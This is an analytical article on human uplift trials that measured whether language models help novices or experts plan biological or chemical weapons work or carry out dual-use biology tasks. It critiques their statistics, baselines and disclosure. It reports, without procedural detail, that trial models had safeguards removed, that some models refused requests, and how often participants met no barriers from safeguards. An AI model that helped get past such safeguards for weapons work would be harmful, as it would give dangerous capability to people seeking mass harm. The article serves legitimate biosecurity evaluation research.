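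*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of safety research, went too far in the opposite direction. It cites the RAND and OpenAI trials as suggesting that current models were not more helpful than internet search. In OpenAI's trial, however, experts with the model did better on average than experts with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant under a strict test, but that does not show that there was no difference.

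### Meta's model and its library

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which Meta gave teams of two six hours to write a plan for a fictional biological or chemical attack. RAND and OpenAI had tested only biology. Meta also gave its AI group much more than a chatbot. In some teams neither member had formal training, and in others both had some training and practical experience in science or operations.

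One set of teams had only the internet. The others also had Llama 3, which could search the web, read PDF files and run calculations. Before the trial, Meta used a keyword search to collect hundreds of relevant scientific papers and loaded them into the system for retrieval.

Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan on criteria such as scientific accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. They followed a structured discussion process like RAND's, and Meta combined their scores into one per plan. Meta found no significant uplift overall, or when it analyzed the two sizes of Llama 3 separately or the biological and chemical scenarios separately. It judged that releasing the models carried a low risk of making biological or chemical attacks more likely.

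As with gpt-oss, anyone can download Llama 3 and add such tools, so it made sense to include them in the test. The drawback is that the trial cannot show which part of the package did what. Let *S*(net) be the average score with only the internet, *S*(library) the score with the internet and the collected papers, and *S*(both) the score with the internet, the papers and the model. Leaving aside the other tools:

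***S*(both) − *S*(net) = [*S*(library) − *S*(net)] + [*S*(both) − *S*(library)]**

Meta measured only the combined effect of the papers and the model. No team had the papers without the model, so the study could not separate what the papers would add on their own from what the model adds for people who already have the papers.

If the trial had found a large benefit, the library might have been the cause. The internet-only teams had to find their own sources, whereas Meta had already done much of that work for the AI group. Even with the same papers, a team of two could not have read hundreds of them in six hours, so the main advantage might have been the speed of the retrieval software. A critic could then have argued that a well-chosen folder of papers with an ordinary search function would have helped just as much.

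Meta found no significant benefit, which could mean that neither Llama 3 nor the retrieved papers helped, or that one helped and the other got in the way. In the chemistry tests by Zhong and colleagues, retrieved passages made some models' answers worse. Llama 3 might have been useful on its own but less useful when the software kept supplying passages of little relevance. The papers might also have been useful to people who could read them directly, without a model summarising them badly. It seems unlikely that such interference was large enough to cancel out a real benefit, but the trial does not rule this out.

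Meta could have settled much of this by adding two groups, one with the internet and the papers in a searchable folder, and the other with the internet and a closed-book version of Llama 3. This would have roughly doubled the number of teams needed, which may be why Meta did not do it.

### What the three trials could detect

A finding of no significant difference is reassuring only if the trial was large enough to detect a difference that would matter. RAND stated that its trial could detect a change of about one point on the nine-point scale. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model of about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the data are compatible with either a fairly large improvement in scores or a considerable decline.

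The one-point figure makes RAND's trial look more sensitive than it was. One point is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have counted as significant. If models truly improved plans by exactly one point, the observed difference would fall below one point about half the time by chance, and RAND would have missed the effect. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The table shows how large the improvement would have had to be in each trial to reach that chance, calculated from RAND's scores and OpenAI's group sizes. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around the average.

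| Trial | Size | Improvement needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | 4 internet-only teams, 8 AI teams | About 1.4 points out of 9 |
| OpenAI, one test | 25 people in each group | About 0.7 standard deviations |
| OpenAI, corrected for 50 tests | 25 people in each group | About 1.2 standard deviations |
| Meta | Not published | Cannot be calculated |

If OpenAI had run only one statistical test, it would have had a good chance of detecting a benefit from GPT-4 only if the average person using the model outscored about 76% of the internet-only group. With the full correction for multiple tests, that threshold rises to about 88%, an improvement few tools could produce in an afternoon. Even with one test, OpenAI would have needed about 310 people in each group to detect an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers often call small.

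Meta wrote that its sample was large enough, based on a preliminary study and a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a trial needs. It did not publish the number of teams, their scores or the size of the effect it had planned to detect. In the same paper, Meta reported that a similar trial on hacking had 62 volunteers. Without the number of teams in the weapons trial, a reader cannot tell whether "no significant uplift" means that Llama 3 made almost no difference or that Meta tested too few teams to detect a difference.

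Larger trials take a lot of work. RAND estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many participants. That would mean about 120 teams and up to 28,800 hours, and the spread of the scores suggests that even this might not be enough. OpenAI had another reason to limit its numbers, since every participant learns something about creating biological threats. RAND suggested making the comparison more precise instead, for example by giving every team the same background information and scoring narrower parts of each plan.

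All three trials scored written work, so even with more participants they could not have shown whether people would succeed in a laboratory, which researchers later tested. Average scores may also be the wrong measure, because the danger comes from the few people who do very well, and a small trial includes hardly any of them. On the task that worried Marcus, the share of experts scoring at least 8 out of 10 rose from 4% to 16%. If that increase were real, OpenAI would have needed about 75 experts in each group, three times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of confirming it with a single test.

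## Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute: trials that informed risk decisions

In 2025, Anthropic ran trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and used the results to help decide how strongly to protect its models. People with its strongest model, Claude Opus 4, scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a large benefit from AI for non-experts writing laboratory procedures. Such trials were rare among AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a survey of seven companies, lists only Anthropic as having run one. It leaves out OpenAI's and Meta's 2024 trials, perhaps because they tested older models.

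### The planning trials

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are increasingly strict sets of precautions. In early 2025, Anthropic's models operated under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

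For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic ran one trial with its own employees and another with people from Sepal, a contractor. Participants had 12 hours across two days to write a plan. One group had only "basic internet resources", and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants could use any software but received no advice about it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

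Anthropic repeated the exercise in May for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. This time it hired all the participants from outside the company, put 8 to 10 people in each group and gave them up to two days. It did not publish the group sizes for the earlier trials.

| Model and participants | Internet-only group | AI group | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | About 2.1 |
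| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | About 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, outside participants | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4, outside participants | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The ratio divides the AI group's average score by the internet-only group's. The scores measure how much of the rubric a plan satisfied, so doubling the score does not mean doubling the chance of success. Every plan in these trials contained at least one critical failure, including one by an Anthropic employee that scored 91%.

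Participants in the Opus 4 trial could use Research, a Claude feature that runs many web searches and combines the results. Anthropic mentions no search feature in its account of the 3.7 Sonnet trials. Search alone probably does not explain Opus 4's higher ratio, because people using Sonnet 4 had the same feature and reached only 1.70. When Deloitte regraded the earlier work with an updated rubric, 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 1.53, not far below Sonnet 4's. But a stronger model may make better use of search, and no group used Opus 4 without it.

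Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts the planning results with a 2023 experiment of similar design that found no significant benefit, and attributes the change to better models. The models had improved, but RAND's teams had also used products that refused many of their requests, while Anthropic removed the safeguards before its trials. Refusals may therefore explain some of the difference between the two results.

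### Turning the ratio into a decision

Anthropic compared the ratio with two thresholds from its own threat analysis. A ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Anthropic has not explained in its system cards how it arrived at these numbers, although it says it uses a probabilistic model to estimate what a trial result means for the real world. For 3.7 Sonnet, it had also decided in advance that an average score of 80% in the AI group would indicate ASL-3 capability.

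Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell short of both levels, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2 but warned that its next model might well need more protection.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was also in the acceptable range below 2.8 under a strict reading of the rule, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3 capability. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the model over three days, also reported substantially increased risk in some areas. The model scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks that it carried out as an agent, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of ASL-3 capability. As a precaution, Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, including automated classifiers that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of harmful material. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

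Anthropic was right not to treat 2.8 as a strict threshold, because the trial could not measure the ratio that precisely. The system card does not define the "±" in its scores. If it is the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.75 to 3.6. Changing the rubric had also cut 3.7 Sonnet's ratio by more than a quarter. Opus 4 was only about 10% below the threshold, so a different but equally sensible rubric might have put it above.

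### How the internet-only score changes the ratio

Because the internet-only score is the divisor, the ratio can change even if the AI group's plans stay the same. The next table keeps the AI group at Opus 4's 63% and varies the internet-only score. The last column gives the ratio if every plan in the AI group were perfect.

| Internet-only score | Difference | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
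| 12.5% | 50.5 points | 5.04 | 8.00 |
| 20% | 43 points | 3.15 | 5.00 |
| 22.5% | 40.5 points | 2.80 | 4.44 |
| **25% (the actual score)** | **38 points** | **2.52** | **4.00** |
| 40% | 23 points | 1.58 | 2.50 |

Opus 4 would have reached the limit if the internet-only group had scored 2.5 percentage points lower. If that group had scored 40%, the same plans would have given a ratio of 1.58, and Opus 4 would have looked safer than 3.7 Sonnet did in February.

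As the last column shows, no model could reach the upper level of 5 with an internet-only score of 25%, because that would require an average score of 125%. *Claude 4 You*, an online commentary on the release, pointed this out. A reply that appears to come from Anthropic acknowledged that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and said that the company measures the risk in several ways.

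Anthropic had given an alternative to the upper level, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but the term is ambiguous. If it means the difference between the groups' scores, no model could have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. If it means the AI group's own score, as it did in the 3.7 Sonnet trials, a model could have reached it with a ratio of 3.2.

The lower level matters more in practice. Once the internet-only group scores above about 36%, even perfect plans produce a ratio below 2.8, so any model would count as acceptable under the rule. The score could rise that far if participants were better trained or had more time, or if ordinary search engines improved. Anthropic tries to account for better search engines by measuring success relative to the tools available in 2023. But its description of "basic internet resources" does not specify whether participants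 could see the AI answers that search engines now provide.

### The 2026 trials: biologists instead of novices

Anthropic had stopped relying on the planning ratio by the time it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its revised policy separates known weapons, which people with basic technical training might produce with a model's help, from new ones that would require expert-backed teams. Anthropic was already applying strong safeguards against the danger from known weapons, so the exact threshold for that danger mattered less to its decisions.

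In the main trial for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult virology task. The rubric included 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

| Group | People or runs | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
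| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The internet-only group had six people, down from 11 in the earlier Opus 4.5 trial. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial wiki page, gives the internet-only average as 11.6 critical failures. No one produced a complete procedure.

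This result bears on whether a model mainly finds what people could find anyway. The method was already published, and the internet-only biologists could look for it, yet they did considerably worse. Mythos Preview could search too, so it may have helped partly by finding the right sources quickly. It probably also helped people combine them into a procedure. The agent's average suggests that the biologists added little to what the model could do alone, although the agent had extra tools and there were only five runs.

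Comparisons between the models are less reliable. People with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than people with the newer Opus 4.6, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. That difference, or chance, may explain why the group with the older model did better.

Anthropic's new benchmark was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures in the AI group. This avoids the ceiling on the ratio and better reflects whether a plan would work, since one critical failure is enough to make it fail. However, the benchmark doesn't take the comparison group into account. If biologists averaged 1.5 failures both with and without the model, the result would count as notable even though the model had not helped.

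Replacing novices with biologists also makes the trial an uncertain guide to how much the model would help someone with an undergraduate degree, the kind of person described in the threshold for known weapons. Biologists may benefit more from a model because they ask better questions and notice more of its errors, or less because they already know much of what it tells them.

In a second Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists had access to the model and web search, but Anthropic describes no comparison group with internet access alone. Outside experts had to judge how much each plan depended on the model. They found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed.

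The internet-only group shrank again for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 along with the safeguarded Fable 5. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates had access to the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet-only group but publishes no scores and does not make clear whether it means statistical significance. Statistical significance with groups this small would require that their scores hardly overlap. If graders had ranked all ten plans, the three internet-only plans would have come last by chance once in 120 times.

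The corresponding biology trial had five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models. The teams had web search through Claude and reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic does not describe any team that had only internet access.

Anthropic found its strongest sign of expert-level help from Mythos 5 in an earlier round of the crop-protection exercise. Two of the three teams led by general microbiologists outperformed all three led by specialists in plant disease. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but the round had no teams working from the internet alone, so the size of the specialists' advantage without the model is unknown. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without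 AI, compared with 16 hours in the exercise.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of team. The system card describes no internet-only group in any of that model's human tests. A new group, Anthropic's own STEM fellows, tried the weapons-design task that the experts had attempted. The fellows found they needed their own scientific knowledge to get useful answers, and graders rated their plans only marginally feasible. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them forward. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2.

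### Small panels and limited disclosure

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably cannot replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, but objects that this conclusion depends on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry. It also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside body to check its biological and chemical findings before release, although Anthropic had done so for some other risks.

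The 2025 decision had a related weakness because it relied on Deloitte for several separate tests. Deloitte graded the planning trial, supplied the specialists who questioned the model, wrote a set of knowledge questions and helped develop the long virology tasks. A mistaken assumption at Deloitte about what makes a plan workable could have affected all of them. Anthropic does not report whether the graders knew which participants had used Claude.

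Epoch AI, a research institute, argued that the tests companies had published were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, because the tests missed physical obstacles and companies disclosed too little for outsiders to know what some of them measured. Anthropic concedes the first point in its 2025 system cards, where it calls written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real events and says it used cautious limits for that reason. It also says that some thresholds and results are too sensitive to publish, but that it shares the full assessment with its outside testing partners. Sensitivity is a good reason to withhold the plans and the rubric, but it is harder to see why it should prevent Anthropic from publishing the scores of three chemists.

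Anthropic had also run a small laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. It took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many experts assume. But the tasks may have been too easy for Claude to help much.

### The UK AI Security Institute's studies

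The UK AI Security Institute is a government organisation that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems. In its main published result, non-experts who used AI to write procedures for a virology task had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with an internet-only group.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as making success "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet-only group succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a 54% success rate in the AI group, or 2.7 times the internet-only rate. If 50% succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 82%, or 1.65 times as high. The report does not give the success rates, so the actual ratio cannot be calculated from it.

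It does not give the number of participants either, but the confidence interval allows a rough estimate. If it is a 95% interval from a simple comparison of two equal groups, each group must have produced at least 130 or so procedures, though one person may have written several. The study was still probably much larger than any of Anthropic's. The lower end of the interval is well above 1, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

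The AI Security Institute scores procedures of this kind out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential part is missing. It tested a selection of the procedures in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. This supports the scoring, but it does not show that the non-experts could have carried out the work themselves.

The institute has also studied novices in the laboratory and reports that they can succeed at hard tasks when they have a language model. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The extra help may have caused this, but people who kept asking questions may also have been more careful or determined. The report gives no internet-only result for these tasks, so its findings do not show how much of the success was due to AI.

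For chemistry, it compares models with experts on written questions but reports no trial of people with and without AI. This leaves a gap in the public evidence, because Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own for its 2025 models and relied partly on the institute's analysis.

The institute says it withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. It does not name the models it tested or say whether they could search the web. Disclosing whether they had web access, along with the group sizes and success rates, would reveal nothing about how to do the work and would let readers judge whether the model added to what people could find by searching or mostly did the searching for them.

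## The Scale AI and SecureBio study: novices on computer-based biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) discloses much more than the UK institute's report. The study compared novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet, using eight sets of biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long virology task, on which the two groups scored about the same. For that task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper.

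### The participants and their tasks

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, collaborated on the study with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. They recruited 57 people in two cohorts. Ten had no science or engineering background and had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered the questions in the first six test sets in the table. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and could program in Python, and they did the coding tasks in the last two test sets.

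| Test set | Tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World-Class Biology | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 13 hours |

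Most of the comparisons therefore depend on ten people, although they answered many questions. For most question sets, two people worked on each question, apparently in each group. Every half hour, participants submitted their best answer so far and their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last report.

The AI group could use the web and several leading models from 2025. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro most, for about a third of their messages. They also had Gemini Deep Research, Google's counterpart to OpenAI's deep research, which was limited to one request an hour and used in 37.5% of tasks. Participants chose when to use it and may have saved it for the hardest questions, so comparing tasks with and without it would not show how much browsing helped.

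### What the internet-only group could use

The internet-only group could use any website but no AI models. Participants used Google's "Web" tab, which shows only links, to avoid the AI summaries in its search results. As in OpenAI's 2024 trial, this group may therefore have had slightly less help than an ordinary search engine gives.

The researchers monitored participants only on the study's own platform and otherwise relied on their honesty, so someone in the internet-only group could have opened a chatbot in another window. This would have raised the group's score and made the models look less helpful than they were. It cannot have happened often on VCT, where the internet-only group scored 5.1% and the AI group 27.7%. Even if all of the internet-only group's correct answers came from secret use of a model, and answers produced that way were as accurate as the AI group's, participants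 would have used a model for only about 18% of their answers (5.1 ÷ 27.7).

Contamination is another concern, because some of the tests are public and participants could find some of their questions online. Leaked answers could have helped either group, and perhaps the AI group more, since Deep Research reads many pages at once. But SecureBio keeps its virology questions private, so leaks are unlikely to explain the large gain on VCT.

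### Large gains on most tests

The AI group scored higher on seven of the eight test sets. The table gives both groups' average scores on three of those seven and on Long-Form Virology.

| Test | Internet-only group | AI group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, best of the three tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
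| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

Novices with AI outscored specialists with web access on VCT, where the specialists averaged about 22%. The novices with AI also outscored specialists on the pathogen test (41.3% to 31.0%) but scored lower on the molecular biology test (25.3% to 32.5%).

The AI group did much better than the internet-only group on two of the three ABC-Bench coding tasks, but both groups scored zero on the third. Biologists with doctorates averaged 24% on ABC-Bench, according to *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a post by Ben Mueller and Seth Donoughe. Donoughe co-authored the study and led SecureBio's AI group.

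VCT's all-or-nothing grading might have hidden some of what the internet-only group had learned, so the researchers also counted how many choices each participant would have had to add or remove to reach the right answer. The AI group was closer by this measure too, at every half-hour report and on all three tests in this format.

The internet-only group's scores stayed roughly level as participants spent more time on most tasks, while the AI group's usually rose. One person without AI wrote that the available sources were far too complex to understand. Another had to sift through papers without knowing which part of the problem mattered. Both could reach the relevant science but struggled to use it. The stopping rule may also have contributed to the flat scores, since participants who felt stuck could give up early.

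### Why "4.16 times more accurate" is too high

The figure of 4.16 in the study's abstract is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), although the abstract states that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. The ratio of the two groups' accuracies is smaller.

If 5% of the internet-only group's answers were correct, the odds of a correct answer were 5 to 95, or 0.0526. Multiplying by 4.16 gives the AI group's odds:

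**0.0526 × 4.16 = 0.219**

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a percentage:

**0.219 ÷ (1 + 0.219) = 18.0%**

This agrees with the "over 17%" in the study. The ratio of accuracies is 18.0 ÷ 5, or 3.6, and the confidence interval converts to about 2.4 to 5.3. The error is modest because both groups usually answered incorrectly. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the study, repeats the claim as "roughly 4x more accurate", which is a fair rounding of 3.6 but is based on the wrong number.

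The difference of about 13 percentage points is just as important. Novices with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong by this estimate. The 5% and 17% come from an analysis that adjusts for variability in the data, not from simple averages of the test scores. This is probably why the AI group's scores in the table above are all much higher than 17%.

### Models often did better without the novices

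On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the participants who used models, and many participants would have done better by copying its answers. Models alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, compared with 25.3% for participants using models, and 63.3% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2%.

Participants had difficulty knowing which answers to trust. In about half of the AI group's records, they expressed doubt when comparing different models' answers, and in 83% they tried to check what a model had told them. Checking can lead a novice to reject a correct answer because a web page seems to contradict it. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring to them would be risky outside a test, where a person might not discover that an answer was wrong until an experiment failed.

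The AI group was also overconfident. When its members reported being completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet-only group. The models therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers only a little.

Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, as the AI group scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on less structured questions. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. There were 18 questions with one participant for each, so the AI group's score amounts to five correct answers and the model's to a little under four.

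### Long-Form Virology: when everyone had the paper

Long-Form Virology was the only test set on which the two groups did not differ significantly. Participants used a computer to plan a complicated piece of virology work. The researchers gave them the standard paper on the method and two hours to study it, then six linked tasks that took up to 11 hours.

Zhang and colleagues think the result arose because participants were given the paper. Novices would normally have to find the publication that described the method and then work out how to apply it, but here they only had to interpret it. If models help mainly by finding the right source, their advantage should shrink when everyone already has it. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, gives the same explanation in its summary.

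In Long-Form Virology, both groups had the same document, so any difference between them would have come from what the models added to it. Overall, the models seem to have added little. Meta's 2024 trial lacked a similar comparison because only the AI group received a library of papers.

Two other observations support the researchers' explanation. In a separate test, they gave four models the task with web access but without the paper, and the models consistently found and cited the right literature. A novice with a browsing model could therefore probably have obtained it without the researchers' help. One member of the internet-only group also wrote that an AI model seemed less necessary for this task because it involved less searching and summarising, though they thought a model would still have made the work faster.

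However, nobody attempted the task without the paper, so the study did not test the explanation directly. That would require four groups, with and without AI and with and without the paper. Let *D*(no paper) be the AI group's lead when nobody receives the paper, and *D*(paper) its lead when everyone does:

**AI's advantage from finding the paper = *D*(no paper) − *D*(paper)**

The study measured only *D*(paper), which was −4.8 points. If the internet-only group could have found the paper easily, *D*(no paper) might also have been close to zero, and the explanation would be wrong.

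There were several other problems with this test, but they do not all affect the same comparison:

| Problem | Comparison between the two groups of people | Comparison between people and models alone |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions for the last task omitted a required section worth 3 of 10 marks | Both groups had the same instructions and were marked on the other seven | People and models had different marking schemes |
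| Models refused some requests | May have reduced the AI group's score | Two of the four models refused most or all requests, lowering the average |
| The models working alone did not receive the paper | No effect | Models had to find the source themselves |

Of these problems, therefore, only refusals are likely to have hidden a benefit for the AI group. The small sample was another limitation. If the 15 people listed for this task means 15 in each group, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if it was about one standard deviation or larger, so it could easily have missed a smaller but useful benefit.

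The two groups tied on the first part of the task, the AI group did significantly better on the fourth, and the internet-only group did better on the second, third and fifth. If having the paper had made the models redundant, the groups should have scored about the same on every part. The models may instead have helped with some parts and misled people on others, which would also produce similar totals.

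The participants' scientific or programming background is a less likely explanation, because people from the same cohort did the ABC-Bench tasks, where the AI group had its largest lead.

### Finding information or correcting mistakes

Finding the right paper cannot explain most of the gains on the other benchmarks. Even virologists can seldom answer VCT's questions by searching. Mueller says success in World-Class Biology often depends on insights that are unpublished or hard to search for, and puts the experts' scores below 15%. Novices with AI still outperformed the internet-only group on both benchmarks.

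To see how the models helped, the researchers had a language model label what participants wrote about their work. Major error correction, which meant spotting and fixing a mistake that would have changed the result, was an estimated 37 percentage points more common with AI (confidence interval 6 to 67). Participants with AI also listed more sources, but independent research did not change significantly. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that correcting errors may explain the gains better than gathering information does, and they rank consulting sources second.

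The lack of a change in independent research does not show that finding information was unimportant, which weakens it as evidence that models do more than search. The label for independent research excluded any research done with a language model. If a participant asked Gemini to find a paper and Gemini found it, the exchange did not count. In about 94% of the AI group's records, participants had used a model to find or confirm information at least once, but the internet-only group had no equivalent activity for comparison.

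The estimated 37-point rise in error correction is also hard to reconcile with the simple counts, which show major corrections at least once in only 17% of the AI group's records and 10% of the internet-only group's. The researchers caution against using these counts to compare the groups, because the counts do not adjust for who did which test. Even so, it is odd that the adjusted figures show a large rise in people feeling overwhelmed when the simple counts show a fall from 21% to 10%.

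Participants gave a different account. When the researchers asked the AI group after each task what help had been most useful, the most common answer was conceptual explanations (35%), followed by finding information (25%). Only 12% of answers were error detection. People may not notice when a model has helped them avoid a mistake, so this does not refute the researchers' view. The preference for conceptual explanations fits the complaint from people without AI that they could find papers but not understand them.

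Both explanations could be true. A model could save a novice from searching when one paper contains the method, and help interpret the literature when no single paper is enough. A study could test this by giving both groups the same sources for every task and recording which mistakes the model caught.

### Safeguards and the choice of participants

The models were commercial products with their safeguards on. The study reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This matches 69 of 77 records, but only 57 people took part in the whole study, so some must have been counted more than once. The figure also depends on whether participants mentioned problems in their notes. Scale Labs describes these participants as "indicating no meaningful barriers", which is a stronger claim than that they did not complain. Still, the AI group's scores show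 that it got a great deal of help despite any refusals.

Some participants already had experience testing language models and writing prompts, which could have made the models look more useful than they would be to most beginners. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that uplift may depend on many user characteristics that researchers do not yet fully understand. It recommends choosing participants who resemble the people of concern and recording their education and experience with AI. One person in the internet-only group also mentioned drawing on past laboratory work, so not everyone in that group was a complete beginner.

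The models have improved considerably since the study, so the size of the gain is probably out of date. Donoughe expects controlled uplift studies to overestimate performance in some ways and "badly underestimate it" in others. This study may overestimate it because it left out the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published the same month by the research group Active Site, is a laboratory trial in which AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed the whole sequence of tasks.

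## Active Site and Los Alamos: internet-only groups in a real laboratory

In the largest public laboratory trial of uplift, novices with AI did no better overall than novices with only the internet. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of the AI group completed three core tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. So few people in either group completed the tasks that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Novices had made large gains on computer-based tasks with models from the same period. The results of a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tended to favour AI, but the study had only ten participants.

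### Eight weeks of laboratory work

Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran its trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. It randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group, and paid both groups by the hour for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

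The first of the five tasks, a warm-up, was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The last task was to measure an amount of RNA. Active Site chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically separate.

Participants worked alone. Active Site told them what result to achieve and trained them only in safety. They had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

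Active Site registered its main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began. The assessors received samples from both groups mixed together under coded names, so they could not favour either group. Most of the assessments were physical measurements, which leave less room for judgement than grading a written plan does.

### What the internet-only group could use

Active Site controlled its internet-only group more tightly than the Scale AI study, which relied largely on participants' honesty. Everyone worked only during sessions, on laptops and phones that Active Site supplied. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked AI sites and AI search summaries for the internet-only group. The two groups worked in separate rooms.

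| Resource | Internet-only group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines, websites, videos, papers and textbooks | Yes | Yes |
| Forums, question-and-answer sites and social media | Read only | Read only |
| Email, messaging and chatrooms | Blocked | Blocked |
| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Blocked | Yes |
| Other companies' models | Blocked | Blocked |
| Study outside the sessions | Forbidden | Forbidden |

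The restrictions on forums and messaging stopped participants from asking a knowledgeable person for help. They applied to both groups, so they did not favour either one. But someone outside a trial could ask for advice, so the trial's baseline represents internet use without that help.

Active Site could not watch people at home, so it asked the internet-only group afterwards whether they had used AI during the study. Of the 76 participants, 65 said never, two said once and two said occasionally. Leaving out those four did not change any conclusion. The other seven gave no answer because they had withdrawn or Active Site had lost contact with them. Active Site counted people who left early as not completing the tasks, so any AI use by those seven is unlikely to have raised the group's success rate.

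The AI group started with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August. The models ran without safety classifiers. All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group.

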